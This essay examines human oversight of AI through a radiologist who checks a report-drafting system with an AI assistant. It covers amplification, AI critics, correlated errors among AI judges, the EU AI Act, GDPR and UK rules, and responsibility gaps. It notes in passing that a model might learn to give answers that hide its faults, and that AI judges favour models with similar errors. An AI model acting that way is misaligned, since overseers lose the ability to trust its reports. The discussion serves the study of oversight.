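Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, compare two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, always carries a notebook in which he writes useful information. He looks up the address in it and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argue that a process we would call thinking if it happened in the head is part of a person's thinking wherever it happens.

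Not every tool qualifies. Otto's notebook has four features that make the case convincing:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some earlier time, which is why it is there.

Clark and Chalmers aren't sure that the fourth condition is necessary. They also think another person could serve the same function as the notebook, and mention a basketball coach whose wife remembered people's names for him.

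In an interview quoted by Downes, who writes about learning and technology, Clark says that people will get used to extending their minds with personalised AI. He says that information stored elsewhere can be part of someone's mind if it is properly integrated with what the brain knows. According to New Scientist, he regards such extension as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries about what happens when the services it relies on are unavailable.

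An assistant that the radiologist uses on every scan easily has the first two features, and it gains the third if she stops questioning it, but it lacks the fourth. Otto judged each address before he wrote it down, so trusting the notebook means trusting his earlier self. The radiologist hasn't previously endorsed the claim that a particular shadow is an old scar, because the assistant has only just produced it. Even if she trusts the assistant as completely as Otto trusts his notebook, she has less reason to.

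### The trouble with automatic endorsement

The third feature causes the difficulty for oversight. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the theory, Clark explains that the person should not usually scrutinise the information critically, as they would another person's opinion. If someone tampered with the notebook and Otto became cautious about it, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. For the same reason, Clark doesn't count looking things up on Google as part of the mind.

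An overseer is supposed to have this caution, so it seems that the radiologist can either make the assistant part of her mind or check its answers, but not both.

The conflict is only partial, because the hospital has two AI systems and her job is to check the one that drafts the reports. She could scrutinise every draft while trusting the assistant's highlights as automatically as she trusts her eyesight. The assistant would then be part of the overseer, and the pair would oversee the drafting system. But neither of them would be checking the assistant, so its mistakes would affect their verdict much as a blind spot in her own vision would.

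Clark also discusses the philosopher Kim Sterelny's objection that information outside the head passes through a space where others may try to deceive us, so we have to guard against deception in a way that we don't with our own memories. Clark replies that people often don't guard against it, which is partly why stage magic works. In his view, a source needs to be only as secure as its normal use requires. That's reasonable for Otto, since few people want to forge his notes. An assistant that reads the AI's drafts is more exposed than Otto's notes, because a confidently worded mistake could sway the assistant as well as the radiologist.

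### The pencil and the mathematician

Other philosophers reject the whole idea. In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is to infer that something is part of a mind because it interacts closely with one. The nerves that drive a muscle are coupled to it but are not part of it. Similarly, even if the radiologist consults her assistant on every scan and trusts it completely, it doesn't follow that the assistant is part of her mind.

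In *Cognitive Spread*, Adams and Maher (a different Adams) reply that the argument was that two coupled things together make up a third thing, not that one is part of the other. In a steam engine's governor, for example, the spinning weights and the throttle valve are both parts of one system, though the weights are not part of the valve.

They accept that close coupling isn't enough. A bungee jumper and the cord are tightly coupled, but nobody supposes that the cord helps the jumper think. For thinking to spread across a system, they argue, the system has to take responsibility for getting things right, which means criticising itself at three levels. Otto and his notebook can do all three:

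- Otto corrects an entry. When he can't find the museum at 11 East 53rd Street, he phones, learns that it is at 11 West 53rd Street and changes the notebook.
- He corrects his method. After several bad mornings he realises that the notes he makes when drunk are unreliable, and he tries other ways of taking them.
- He is prepared to give up the whole practice. If a tremor makes his writing illegible, he may abandon the notebook.

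This condition suits an overseer much better than automatic endorsement does. A radiologist meets the condition if she corrects the assistant's errors, learns where not to rely on it and would stop using it if it proved unreliable. If she signs whatever the assistant recommends, the two are just as tightly coupled, but the pair doesn't correct its own errors.

One might object that the person is doing all the criticising. Adams and Maher answer that not every part of a mind has to take responsibility for the whole; Inga's memories, for example, don't. That is a fair account of minds, but it makes oversight depend heavily on whether the radiologist can still criticise the assistant. If she has adopted its standard for which nodules matter, she will find little to correct at any of the three levels.

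Adams and Aizawa also argue that the brain processes information by different principles from the devices people use. Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replies that much of the dispute is a failure of communication. Whoever is right about minds, such differences are useful in oversight, because a second checker that worked exactly like the first would miss the same things.

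A hospital needs to know whether the human and the assistant together catch the drafting system's mistakes. It doesn't need to settle the philosophical question of whether the two form a single mind or agent. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts extended-mind theory with the study of distributed cognition, which examines how people and tools share a task more than whose mind the tools belong to. Similarly, Baum and Laux describe a person and a machine as one cognitive system without claiming that they are a joint agent.

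### A person helped by copies of the AI

AI developers often train a model by having people judge its answers, and such a pair might be able to judge some answers that are too difficult for people alone. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting the person use copies of the model being trained. The paper calls the person H, the model X and the team Amplify^H(X). The model learns to give the team's answers. As the model improves, so does the team, which gives the model better answers to imitate.

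They illustrate this with the choice between two designs for a city's public transport. No one can judge the designs at a glance, and evidence about how they turn out would take ten years to arrive. One step of the method might go like this:

1. The person breaks the question into smaller ones, such as which design is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each.
2. Copies of the model answer these separately. Suppose they report that design A would carry more passengers, that design B is cheaper and that A's tunnel might flood.
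3. The person weighs the answers and chooses B. This involves a value judgment about how much money and risk the extra passengers are worth.
4. The model learns to predict this choice directly from the original question.

In the next round, each copy can by itself answer a question that previously took the whole team. Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn the person's values along with the skill, since the only standard for a good answer is how the person combines the answers to smaller questions.

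Their experiments were much simpler. They used five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-written program took the person's place. The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as it did when trained on the correct answers. The program had to break down only 6,000 to 24,000 questions per task, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues say these results don't show whether people can break down interesting questions about the real world.

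The program could also look up basic facts, such as whether two points in the network were connected, without relying on the model. When a copy of the model suggested the first step of a route, the program checked that the step existed. A person comparing transport designs might have no such way to check a cost estimate. Unchecked mistakes in the smaller answers can add up. If each of three answers has a 90% chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is about 73%.

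The person's share of the work may also shrink. To save effort, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate the person's decisions, and that model does most of the supervising. They expect that a sophisticated model could eventually choose the smaller questions and help weigh the answers. The overseer would then still include a person in some sense, but AI would do nearly all of the thinking.

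*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the team also inspects the model whenever training changes it. The model then helps to evaluate itself, so any blind spot it has is also in the overseer. The person can still catch some mistakes, because a model can get a large question wrong and the smaller ones right. If it wrongly recommends design A but correctly reports the flood risk when asked about the tunnel, the person can see that the two answers conflict. This fails if the model is also wrong about the tunnel, or if it has learned to give answers that hide its faults.

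### AI critics

A simpler way to help the overseer is to have an AI criticise the output and let the person decide which criticisms are right. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes this as a form of "scalable oversight", which aims to help people evaluate AI output that is too difficult or expensive to check directly. It cites an early success in which evaluators found about 50% more flaws in a set of summaries when they saw an AI's critiques.

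A critic that finds more flaws may also invent some. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI found that LLM critics caught more bugs in computer code than paid human reviewers did, but sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The people contributed usefully, but mainly by rejecting the critic's false reports rather than by finding bugs it had missed.

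People need some help. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that didn't show. When they missed the hidden defects, they were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks or never produced the evidence that would have exposed the problem, and others had the evidence but misread it. The experiment didn't include a critic, which might have helped by telling people where to look, but someone who misreads the evidence of a defect could also misread a critique of it.

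People can also improve on an AI that is better than they are. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small model correctly answered 46.1% of a set of math questions from China's university entrance exam. People did worse than the model on their own, but reached 53.1% when they critiqued its answers and 56.3% when the model critiqued the answers and they critiqued its critiques. Accuracy is a better measure here than the number of flaws found, because it also accounts for correct answers that people reject.

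These gains are modest. If the percentages are fractions of 128, as they appear to be, the first gain is nine answers and the second is four. The model was also weak, so it made plenty of mistakes for people to find. In a similar test with a larger model, people became more confident as they moved from answers to critiques, but *Looks Fine to Me* shows that greater confidence is not evidence of better checking.

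### Mistakes the assistant doesn't share

All these methods rely on the assistant's making different mistakes from the system it helps to check. Suppose that an X-ray can only be normal or abnormal, that the drafting system gets ten out of every 100 wrong, and that the assistant questions a draft whenever its own reading differs. The assistant's usefulness then depends on how far its errors overlap with the drafting system's:

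| Assistant | Wrong drafts it questions (of 10) | Good drafts it questions (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% accurate, errors unrelated to the drafting system's | 9 | 9 |
| 90% accurate, 7 of its 10 errors shared | 3 | 3 |
| 80% accurate, errors unrelated | 8 | 18 |

The first two assistants are equally accurate, but the first catches three times as many wrong drafts. Even the third catches far more than the second, though it raises many more false alarms. A hospital that chose an assistant by accuracy alone might therefore buy the wrong one.

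Researchers can measure this overlap. One measure, error consistency, starts with the share of cases in which two systems are both right or both wrong (c_obs) and compares it with the share one would expect if their errors were unrelated (c_exp):

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two systems that are each 90% accurate, c_exp is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. The second assistant and the drafting system are both right on 87 X-rays and both wrong on seven, so c_obs is 0.94 and k is about 0.67, compared with zero for the first assistant.

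Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refine the measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Their version doesn't count two different wrong answers as agreement, and it accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer. They used it to test AI judges, models that grade other models' answers. Nine judges decided whether answers to 8,707 difficult questions were right, without seeing the official solutions.

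All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. One judge, a large Qwen model made by Alibaba, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model made by Meta. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

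Earlier research showed that models favour their own output, so a model makes a poor sole judge of itself. Goel and colleagues' result suggests that using a different model isn't a complete solution, because it may make similar mistakes. A hospital can't assume that an assistant from another company will have different blind spots from the drafting system, so it would have to test both on the same X-rays.

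The problem may also grow as AI improves. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes than their accuracy would explain. If the trend continues, AI checkers will become more likely to share the mistakes that remain, while people will rely on the checkers more because those mistakes are hard for people to find.

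That is worrying, but the evidence has limits. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the trend may not hold for much stronger ones. The tests used multiple-choice questions, while a radiology report is free text. The results are also correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without changing its abilities. Better models also make fewer mistakes overall, so a pair could share a larger proportion of their mistakes and still let fewer through.

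Goel and colleagues also found that stronger models learn more from weaker ones when the two make different mistakes. They trained stronger models on labels produced by weaker ones that had practised the task. The weaker models had started only 4.1 percentage points ahead, but the stronger models improved by 7.4 points on average. An overseer can improve a system without being better than it, as long as the overseer is right about some things the system gets wrong.

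The same applies to the person in the pair. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers added little to the automated check because they tended to miss the same commands it did.

### Do pairs do better than their better member?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Medical Economics, reporting on an essay in the medical journal JAMA, explains that in these experiments, pairing people with an AI improved the results when the people were better than the AI, but made them significantly worse when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies similarly found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone.

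A human and an assistant together can be less accurate than the assistant alone. Suppose each X-ray is either normal or abnormal, the radiologist reads 80 of every 100 correctly, the assistant reads 90 correctly, and their errors are unrelated. They are both right on 72 and both wrong on two. They disagree on the other 26, and the assistant is right on 18 of those. If the radiologist could always tell which of them was right, the pair would get 98 right. If she sides with the assistant in half the disagreements, chosen at random, they will get about 85. To beat the assistant, she has to settle more than 18 of the 26 disagreements correctly, because she would get 18 right by always deferring to it.

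People often don't defer to the assistant when they should. The essay cites evidence that about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion find it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. It also compares medicine with chess, where human–AI teams once had an advantage but AI alone had overtaken them by 2017.

The essay argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than physicians using AI. Two of its four authors have business interests in medical AI. The authors acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simulated cases and that some recent studies found physicians equal to or better than AI. Still, the meta-analysis covers many fields besides medicine, so the general pattern doesn't depend on their view of physicians.

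These studies mostly measure whether a pair gives the right answer, while an overseer has to catch another system's wrong answers. But the same reasoning applies when the radiologist and the assistant disagree about a draft. If she can't tell when the assistant is wrong, the hospital would catch more errors by letting the assistant decide alone which drafts to hold back. She can be less accurate than the assistant overall and still improve on its decisions if she has information it lacks. For example, the surgeon might have told her that the patient had part of a lung removed last month, so she recognises that what the assistant labels a collapsed lung is the expected result of the operation.

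## What does the law require of the human overseer?

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many used in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. Data protection law separately restricts some decisions made without a human, and Britain now has its own version of those restrictions. A hospital may therefore have to keep a radiologist involved in deciding which draft reports to hold back, even if it might catch more errors by letting an assistant decide alone.

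Most of these duties fall on organisations, not on the overseer. Article 14 of the AI Act, titled "Human oversight", requires the company that supplies the AI to make certain things possible for the radiologist, but it doesn't require her to do anything. Article 26 requires the hospital to choose a suitable person and support her.

### Article 14, clause by clause

The provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

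1. Understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly. The radiologist might need to know that the drafting system often misses small nodules.
2. Remain aware of possible automation bias.
3. Interpret the output correctly, using the interpretation tools available. If a draft describes a fracture as "probable", she should know roughly how likely that is.
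4. Decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

The list in Article 14 overlaps with the four conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. The first three items mostly concern epistemic access, and the last two concern causal power. Awareness of automation bias might help with self-control, but Article 14 doesn't mention fatigue or the time an overseer has for each case, and it doesn't cover her intentions.

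### What the maker builds and what the hospital does

The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. For example, the maker of the drafting system could add a button that suspends it and tell the hospital how to train its radiologists.

| | Provider (the maker) | Deployer (the hospital) |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Designs the system so that people can oversee it, and describes the oversight measures in the instructions | Assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |
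| During use | Corrects, disables or recalls a system that breaks the rules | Follows the instructions, monitors the system, and suspends it and reports the problem if it seems to present a serious risk |
| Records | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Does the same |

The Act leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff, so it sets no minimum time for reading an X-ray. A radiologist with two minutes per patient could argue that she lacks "the necessary support", but the Act doesn't define what support is necessary.

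None of these duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed Articles 14 and 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring or credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review gives medical devices as an example, so the later date probably applies to the radiologist's drafting system. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the wording of Article 14 hasn't changed.

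Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If a private hospital starts using a drafting system in 2027 and the maker never significantly redesigns it, these duties may never apply to that system. For systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. The Commission can also limit Article 14 for some products if product law protects people at least as well.

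### A duty to be aware of a bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that it will be hard to enforce, partly because the duty falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital decides how many reports the radiologist reads and how much training she gets, which also affect how much she relies on the drafts. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers such as the hospital should also have to raise awareness of automation bias, as part of supplying trained and competent people, although Article 26 doesn't mention it.

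Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a warning to the manual doesn't satisfy Article 14, because the article requires oversight to be effective. Experiments by Skitka's group give them some support, since reminders to verify didn't help and training helped only partly. A radiologist could know about the bias and still overlook a nodule that the draft left out.

A violation would also be hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, though courts do judge other states of mind, such as intent. Evidence that the overseer's decisions were biased would be more natural, but one wrongly approved draft doesn't show bias, because she may have studied the image carefully and made an honest mistake. Psychologists usually need many decisions to detect a bias, and recreating a hospital's whole process as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on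 expert witnesses, who could examine her training and the time stamps on her approvals.

Even an expert needs to know what the right decision would have been to tell whether an overseer relied too much on an AI. Laux and Ruschemeier describe an AI that selects candidates for job interviews. Its provider treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. The AI picks four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who approves the list may have relied on the AI too much, or may have looked at the candidates and judged the choice fair. EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed percentage, so the provider's threshold isn't enough to tell which happened.

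This objection is weaker for X-rays. A hospital can plant drafts with known errors, so it knows the right answers and has many decisions to examine. If radiologists miss errors in the drafts that they would have caught reading the same images alone, that is good evidence of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require something so costly.

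They also worry that a provider could respond to the duty by encouraging overseers to doubt the system too much. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a provider has more legal reason to prevent wrongly accepted drafts than wrongly rejected ones. They suggest that lawmakers may have preferred some human error to a shift of power to machines. They propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

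### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's consent.

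Because of the word "solely", an organisation could seemingly avoid the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for each applicant. The lender formally decided whether to grant the loan, but the court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if it plays a decisive role in the lender's decision. Otherwise, both companies could avoid the rule, the agency by saying that it made no decision and the lender by saying that a person made it.

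According to Laux and Ruschemeier, a lender can give its staff full authority to override a credit score and still have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR if the staff nearly always follow the score. They conclude that complying with the AI Act's oversight rules doesn't guarantee that a decision counts as human under the GDPR.

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22, as worded, depends on whether a human was part of the decision, while Article 14 depends on whether the human was effective. The SCHUFA judgment narrows this difference, because a human who adds nothing may no longer be enough under Article 22 either. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), narrows it further by using Article 14 to help explain when human intervention is meaningful.

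As with programmers' approvals of an agent's commands, a high rate of agreement doesn't show whether a loan officer depended on the scores or merely agreed with them. A court would need to know what else the officer looked at and whether that information ever changed the result. The same would be true of a radiologist's approvals, if a court accepted that an X-ray report was a decision that significantly affected the patient.

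### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that four new articles replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. The law firm Stevens & Bolton says the rules cover decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are made without "meaningful human involvement". A decision with such effects is therefore still covered if an employee clicks "approve" without looking.

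The new rules also allow more automation. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". Britain has therefore made it harder for a token reviewer to count as human involvement, but organisations also have less reason to use one because they can more often automate decisions openly.

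Some organisations don't seem to realise that their human involvement is too slight. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about recruitment and found that many of those using automation were probably making solely automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The checklist in the ICO's *Human review* is more concrete than Article 14. It recommends independent, trained reviewers with manageable caseloads, and a log of when and why they override the AI. The log is useful, but it can't include errors that reviewers miss.

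In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, went further in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, quotes its conclusion that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission, power and enough time to act on that view.

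The committee's standard is stricter than Baum and Laux's test for complementary judgment, which a radiologist passes if she could in principle have reached the same view by other means. The committee also considers how she actually reached her view. If she opens the draft first and then sees what it describes, she may fail. But almost any reviewer who sees an AI's output will be influenced by it to some degree, so much depends on what "simply" means. A radiologist who changes her mind because the draft mentions a fracture she can then see for herself should surely pass.

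The report isn't law. The government had two months to respond, and the campaign group Privacy International says the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Two people and a face match

Baum and Laux claim that oversight belongs to someone who can interrupt a process (a switch), not to someone whose approval it needs (a gate). This is hard to reconcile with the fifth paragraph of Article 14, which covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The system must also log who they were.

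Baum and Laux's definition makes any mandatory sign-off a gate, however routine, so the AI Act's article on human oversight includes two gates. They could reply that the paragraph requiring two people to confirm a match does so "in addition" to the ordinary measures, so it could be a separate safeguard that happens to appear in the same article. They could also treat the matching as the process, since the system produces matches whether or not anyone confirms them. But their definition depends on whether a decision can take effect without sign-off, and here no action can follow without the two people. They also say that they aren't trying to define the Act's own terms.

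The last reply is the best, but if it is right, the claim isn't a reading of the law. The clause on automation bias also suggests that it isn't, because the clause specifically mentions systems that give information or recommendations for decisions people take. Someone who takes such a decision is usually a gate, yet Article 14 treats that person as an overseer who needs protection from the bias. So the radiologist who signs reports can be an overseer under the Act.

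As with two AI systems, requiring two people helps most if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of them catches 80 of every 100 false matches. Both will approve only about four of the 100 if their errors are unrelated, but 20 if they always miss the same ones. The word "separately" suggests that they shouldn't copy each other, but the paragraph doesn't stop them from using the same AI assistant. EU or national law can also exempt police, migration, border control and asylum authorities from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate, and these authorities are probably among the main users of such systems.

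### Is a token human worse than none?

Some critics think requiring a human overseer can do harm, because the human's presence makes an automated decision look more legitimate than it is. A witness quoted by openparliament.ca told Canadian parliamentarians that people often spend three to five seconds on an automated decision so that an organisation can say a human made it. The witness called this "quasi-automation". Crick summarises Green's 2022 review of 41 policies that require human oversight. Green argues that these policies often rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, and that the policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems.

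The experiments described earlier support the first part of that argument. If a hospital tells patients that a radiologist checks every report, but she misses most of the errors in the drafts, patients may trust the reports too much, and managers may feel less need to fix the drafting system. It is harder to show that the requirement leaves people worse off overall, because the alternative might be the same flawed system with no human reviewer.

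Defenders of human oversight can point out that it has purposes besides catching errors. Crick also cites work by Crootof and colleagues, who describe other roles for the human, such as explaining a decision, being accountable for it or slowing the process down. A patient who receives a puzzling report can ask the radiologist about it, even if the radiologist would have missed the error on her own. And when the radiologist asks for more time, she can cite the legal duty to give overseers training, authority and support.

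This defence works better for Article 14 than for a rule that only requires someone to be present. Crick thinks such provisions are valuable because they define what oversight consists of. But the defence doesn't justify telling patients that a human check makes the reports safe unless someone has measured how many errors the check catches.

### When the overseer's assistant is also an AI

None of these rules directly addresses an overseer who uses a second AI to check the first. Article 14 allows it and refers to "interface tools" and "interpretation tools", which could include an AI assistant. The overseer must still be a natural person, so the hospital can't assign the role to the assistant, or to the radiologist and assistant jointly. But the rules don't require the assistant to be independent of the system it helps to check, or the radiologist to be able to oversee that system without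 the assistant.

The duty about automation bias applies to the output of a high-risk system. If the assistant isn't high-risk, the duty covers the radiologist's reliance on the drafts but not her reliance on the assistant's assessments of them. An assistant that highlights X-rays and recommends whether to approve a report would probably count as a medical device, so it might be high-risk. Article 14 would then apply to each program separately, and she would be expected to oversee both. It isn't clear that either maker would have to test whether the two programs make the same mistakes.

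Other assistants could more easily fall outside the rules. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product. Under the 2026 amendments, a component counts as a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the amending regulation, systems intended only for user assistance or convenience have no safety function, so they count only if their failure would be dangerous. A company that sells its assistant as a way to save time could argue that it isn't a safety component, but the argument would fail if the assistant's malfunctions endangered patients.

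In fields such as hiring and credit, a further exception covers some systems that aren't meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people can still over-rely on a system meant only to support a decision, and that providers judge for themselves whether the exception applies. They suggest that providers should first have to check their systems against the clause on automation bias. The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which may eventually clarify some of this.

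The AI Act requires human oversight to address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines to include unintended uses that result from interaction with other AI systems. If the maker of the drafting system can foresee that tired radiologists will paste its drafts into a chatbot and ask whether they look right, it may have to consider that risk. If the maker intended radiologists to use an assistant, that wouldn't be misuse, but Article 14 also covers risks from intended use.

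The SCHUFA judgment may apply more broadly, since the court considered the whole process behind a loan. Suppose one AI scores an applicant, a second AI recommends accepting the score, and a loan officer follows the recommendation without looking at anything else. Both AIs are automated processing, so adding the second hardly makes the decision more human. The British test should give the same result, because the officer's involvement is no more meaningful than with one AI.

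The Joint Committee's standard is less clear here. If the officer's view comes from the second AI, the output under review hasn't directly shaped it, but the officer still hasn't reached an independent view. To apply the standard to assisted reviewers, a regulator would have to ask what shaped the second AI's recommendation as well as the officer's view.

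## Who is held responsible when the human check fails?

A hospital can train its radiologist and give her authority and enough time, and she may still sign a draft report that missed a tumour. The duties in the AI Act don't settle who is then to blame. Some philosophers fear that nobody may be. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that people will blame whoever was closest to the mistake, even if that person could hardly have prevented it.

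### A machine nobody can predict

The fear that nobody is to blame goes back to *The Responsibility Gap*, a 2004 article by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it meets new cases.
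3. Its maker and its user therefore can't predict what it will do.
4. So neither of them is responsible for harm that results from what it has learned.
5. The machine can't bear responsibility either, so nobody does.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which is unrealistic, or accept that traditional ways of assigning responsibility don't cover them.

The fourth step is the weakest. Nobody can predict which tumours the drafting system will miss, but everyone knows that it will miss some. A hospital that uses it anyway has to answer for that choice, much as Bublitz and colleagues say of people who use an unpredictable BCI. But the choice may be reasonable. In the chest X-ray study described earlier, the AI's drafts missed findings about as often as radiologists' own reports did, so a hospital could rely on such a system without being at fault when it fails.

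Careful doctors working alone also miss tumours, and few people think somebody must be to blame each time, so harm without fault isn't enough to create a responsibility gap. The argument is more troubling when the mistake would count as negligence in a person. Suppose the system misses a tumour so large that any competent radiologist reading the image would have seen it. A program can't be negligent, so if the maker tested it properly and the hospital chose it sensibly, only the radiologist is left. She may not be to blame either if her assistant cropped the tumour out of the image.

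### Four gaps, or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that several problems are hiding under one name. They separate four:

- Culpability: nobody deserves blame or punishment for the harm. The cropped tumour may be an example.
- Moral accountability: nobody can explain their part in the harm to the people affected. The radiologist may be unable to tell her patient why she took a shadow for a scar, if the reason lies in how the assistant described it.
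- Public accountability: officials can't explain a decision to the public or to the bodies that supervise them. The head of a public hospital may not know why the drafting system does worse on one group of patients.
- Active responsibility: people don't recognise that preventing the harm is their job. The radiologist counts on the assistant to catch errors, while the assistant's maker counts on her.

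An insurer could compensate the patient in full without closing any of the four gaps. The gap in active responsibility can exist for years before anyone is hurt, which gives a hospital time to find it.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates any such gap. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice with room for new kinds of technology. When a draft harms a patient, people can ask the radiologist to explain her decision, make the hospital change its procedures, and correct the program itself.

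This reply works well against the gaps in accountability, since a hospital can keep better records and require the maker to explain its product. It works less well for culpability. Retraining a program may prevent the next death, but a family that wants to know who wronged their mother would probably not accept retraining as an answer. A thorough investigation of an accident often turns up somebody's careless decision, and here it might be that of the engineer who let the assistant crop images without marking the crop. But several reasonable decisions can also combine into a bad result, so even a thorough investigation may find nobody culpable.

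### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed a way to prevent these gaps in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. The phrase "meaningful human control" came from debates about autonomous weapons, where nobody could say exactly what it meant. Their definition sets two conditions for the people and machines together, and doesn't require anyone to operate the machine directly.

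The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. One can test it by asking whether the behaviour would change if a reason or fact were different. For example, would the final report mention a tumour if the patient had one? If the surgeon told the radiologist about a recent operation, would the report take account of it?

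The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system underst

s, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others could rightly hold them to account for those effects.

A good assistant can improve tracking by pointing out facts the radiologist would have missed. But tracking can also succeed without her. If the two programs are accurate enough, the report will usually mention the tumour even if she signs without looking, though it won't reflect anything only she knows, such as what the surgeon told her.

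Tracing is harder to satisfy here. The radiologist signed the report and knows that she will have to answer for it, but she may have no way of learning when the assistant crops an image. An engineer at the company that made the assistant knows about the cropping, but may believe that the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis. Tracing fails because it requires one person to have both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. The hospital could fix this by telling the radiologist about the cropping and giving her the full image.

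Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons count when people disagree. A hospital manager may want reports out within the hour, while the radiologist wants to look twice. An assistant tuned for speed responds to a human reason, but it is the manager's rather than the radiologist's. The definition refers to the relevant moral reasons, so someone still has to decide how much weight speed deserves, and that decision largely determines whether the assistant meets the definition.

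### The crumple zone

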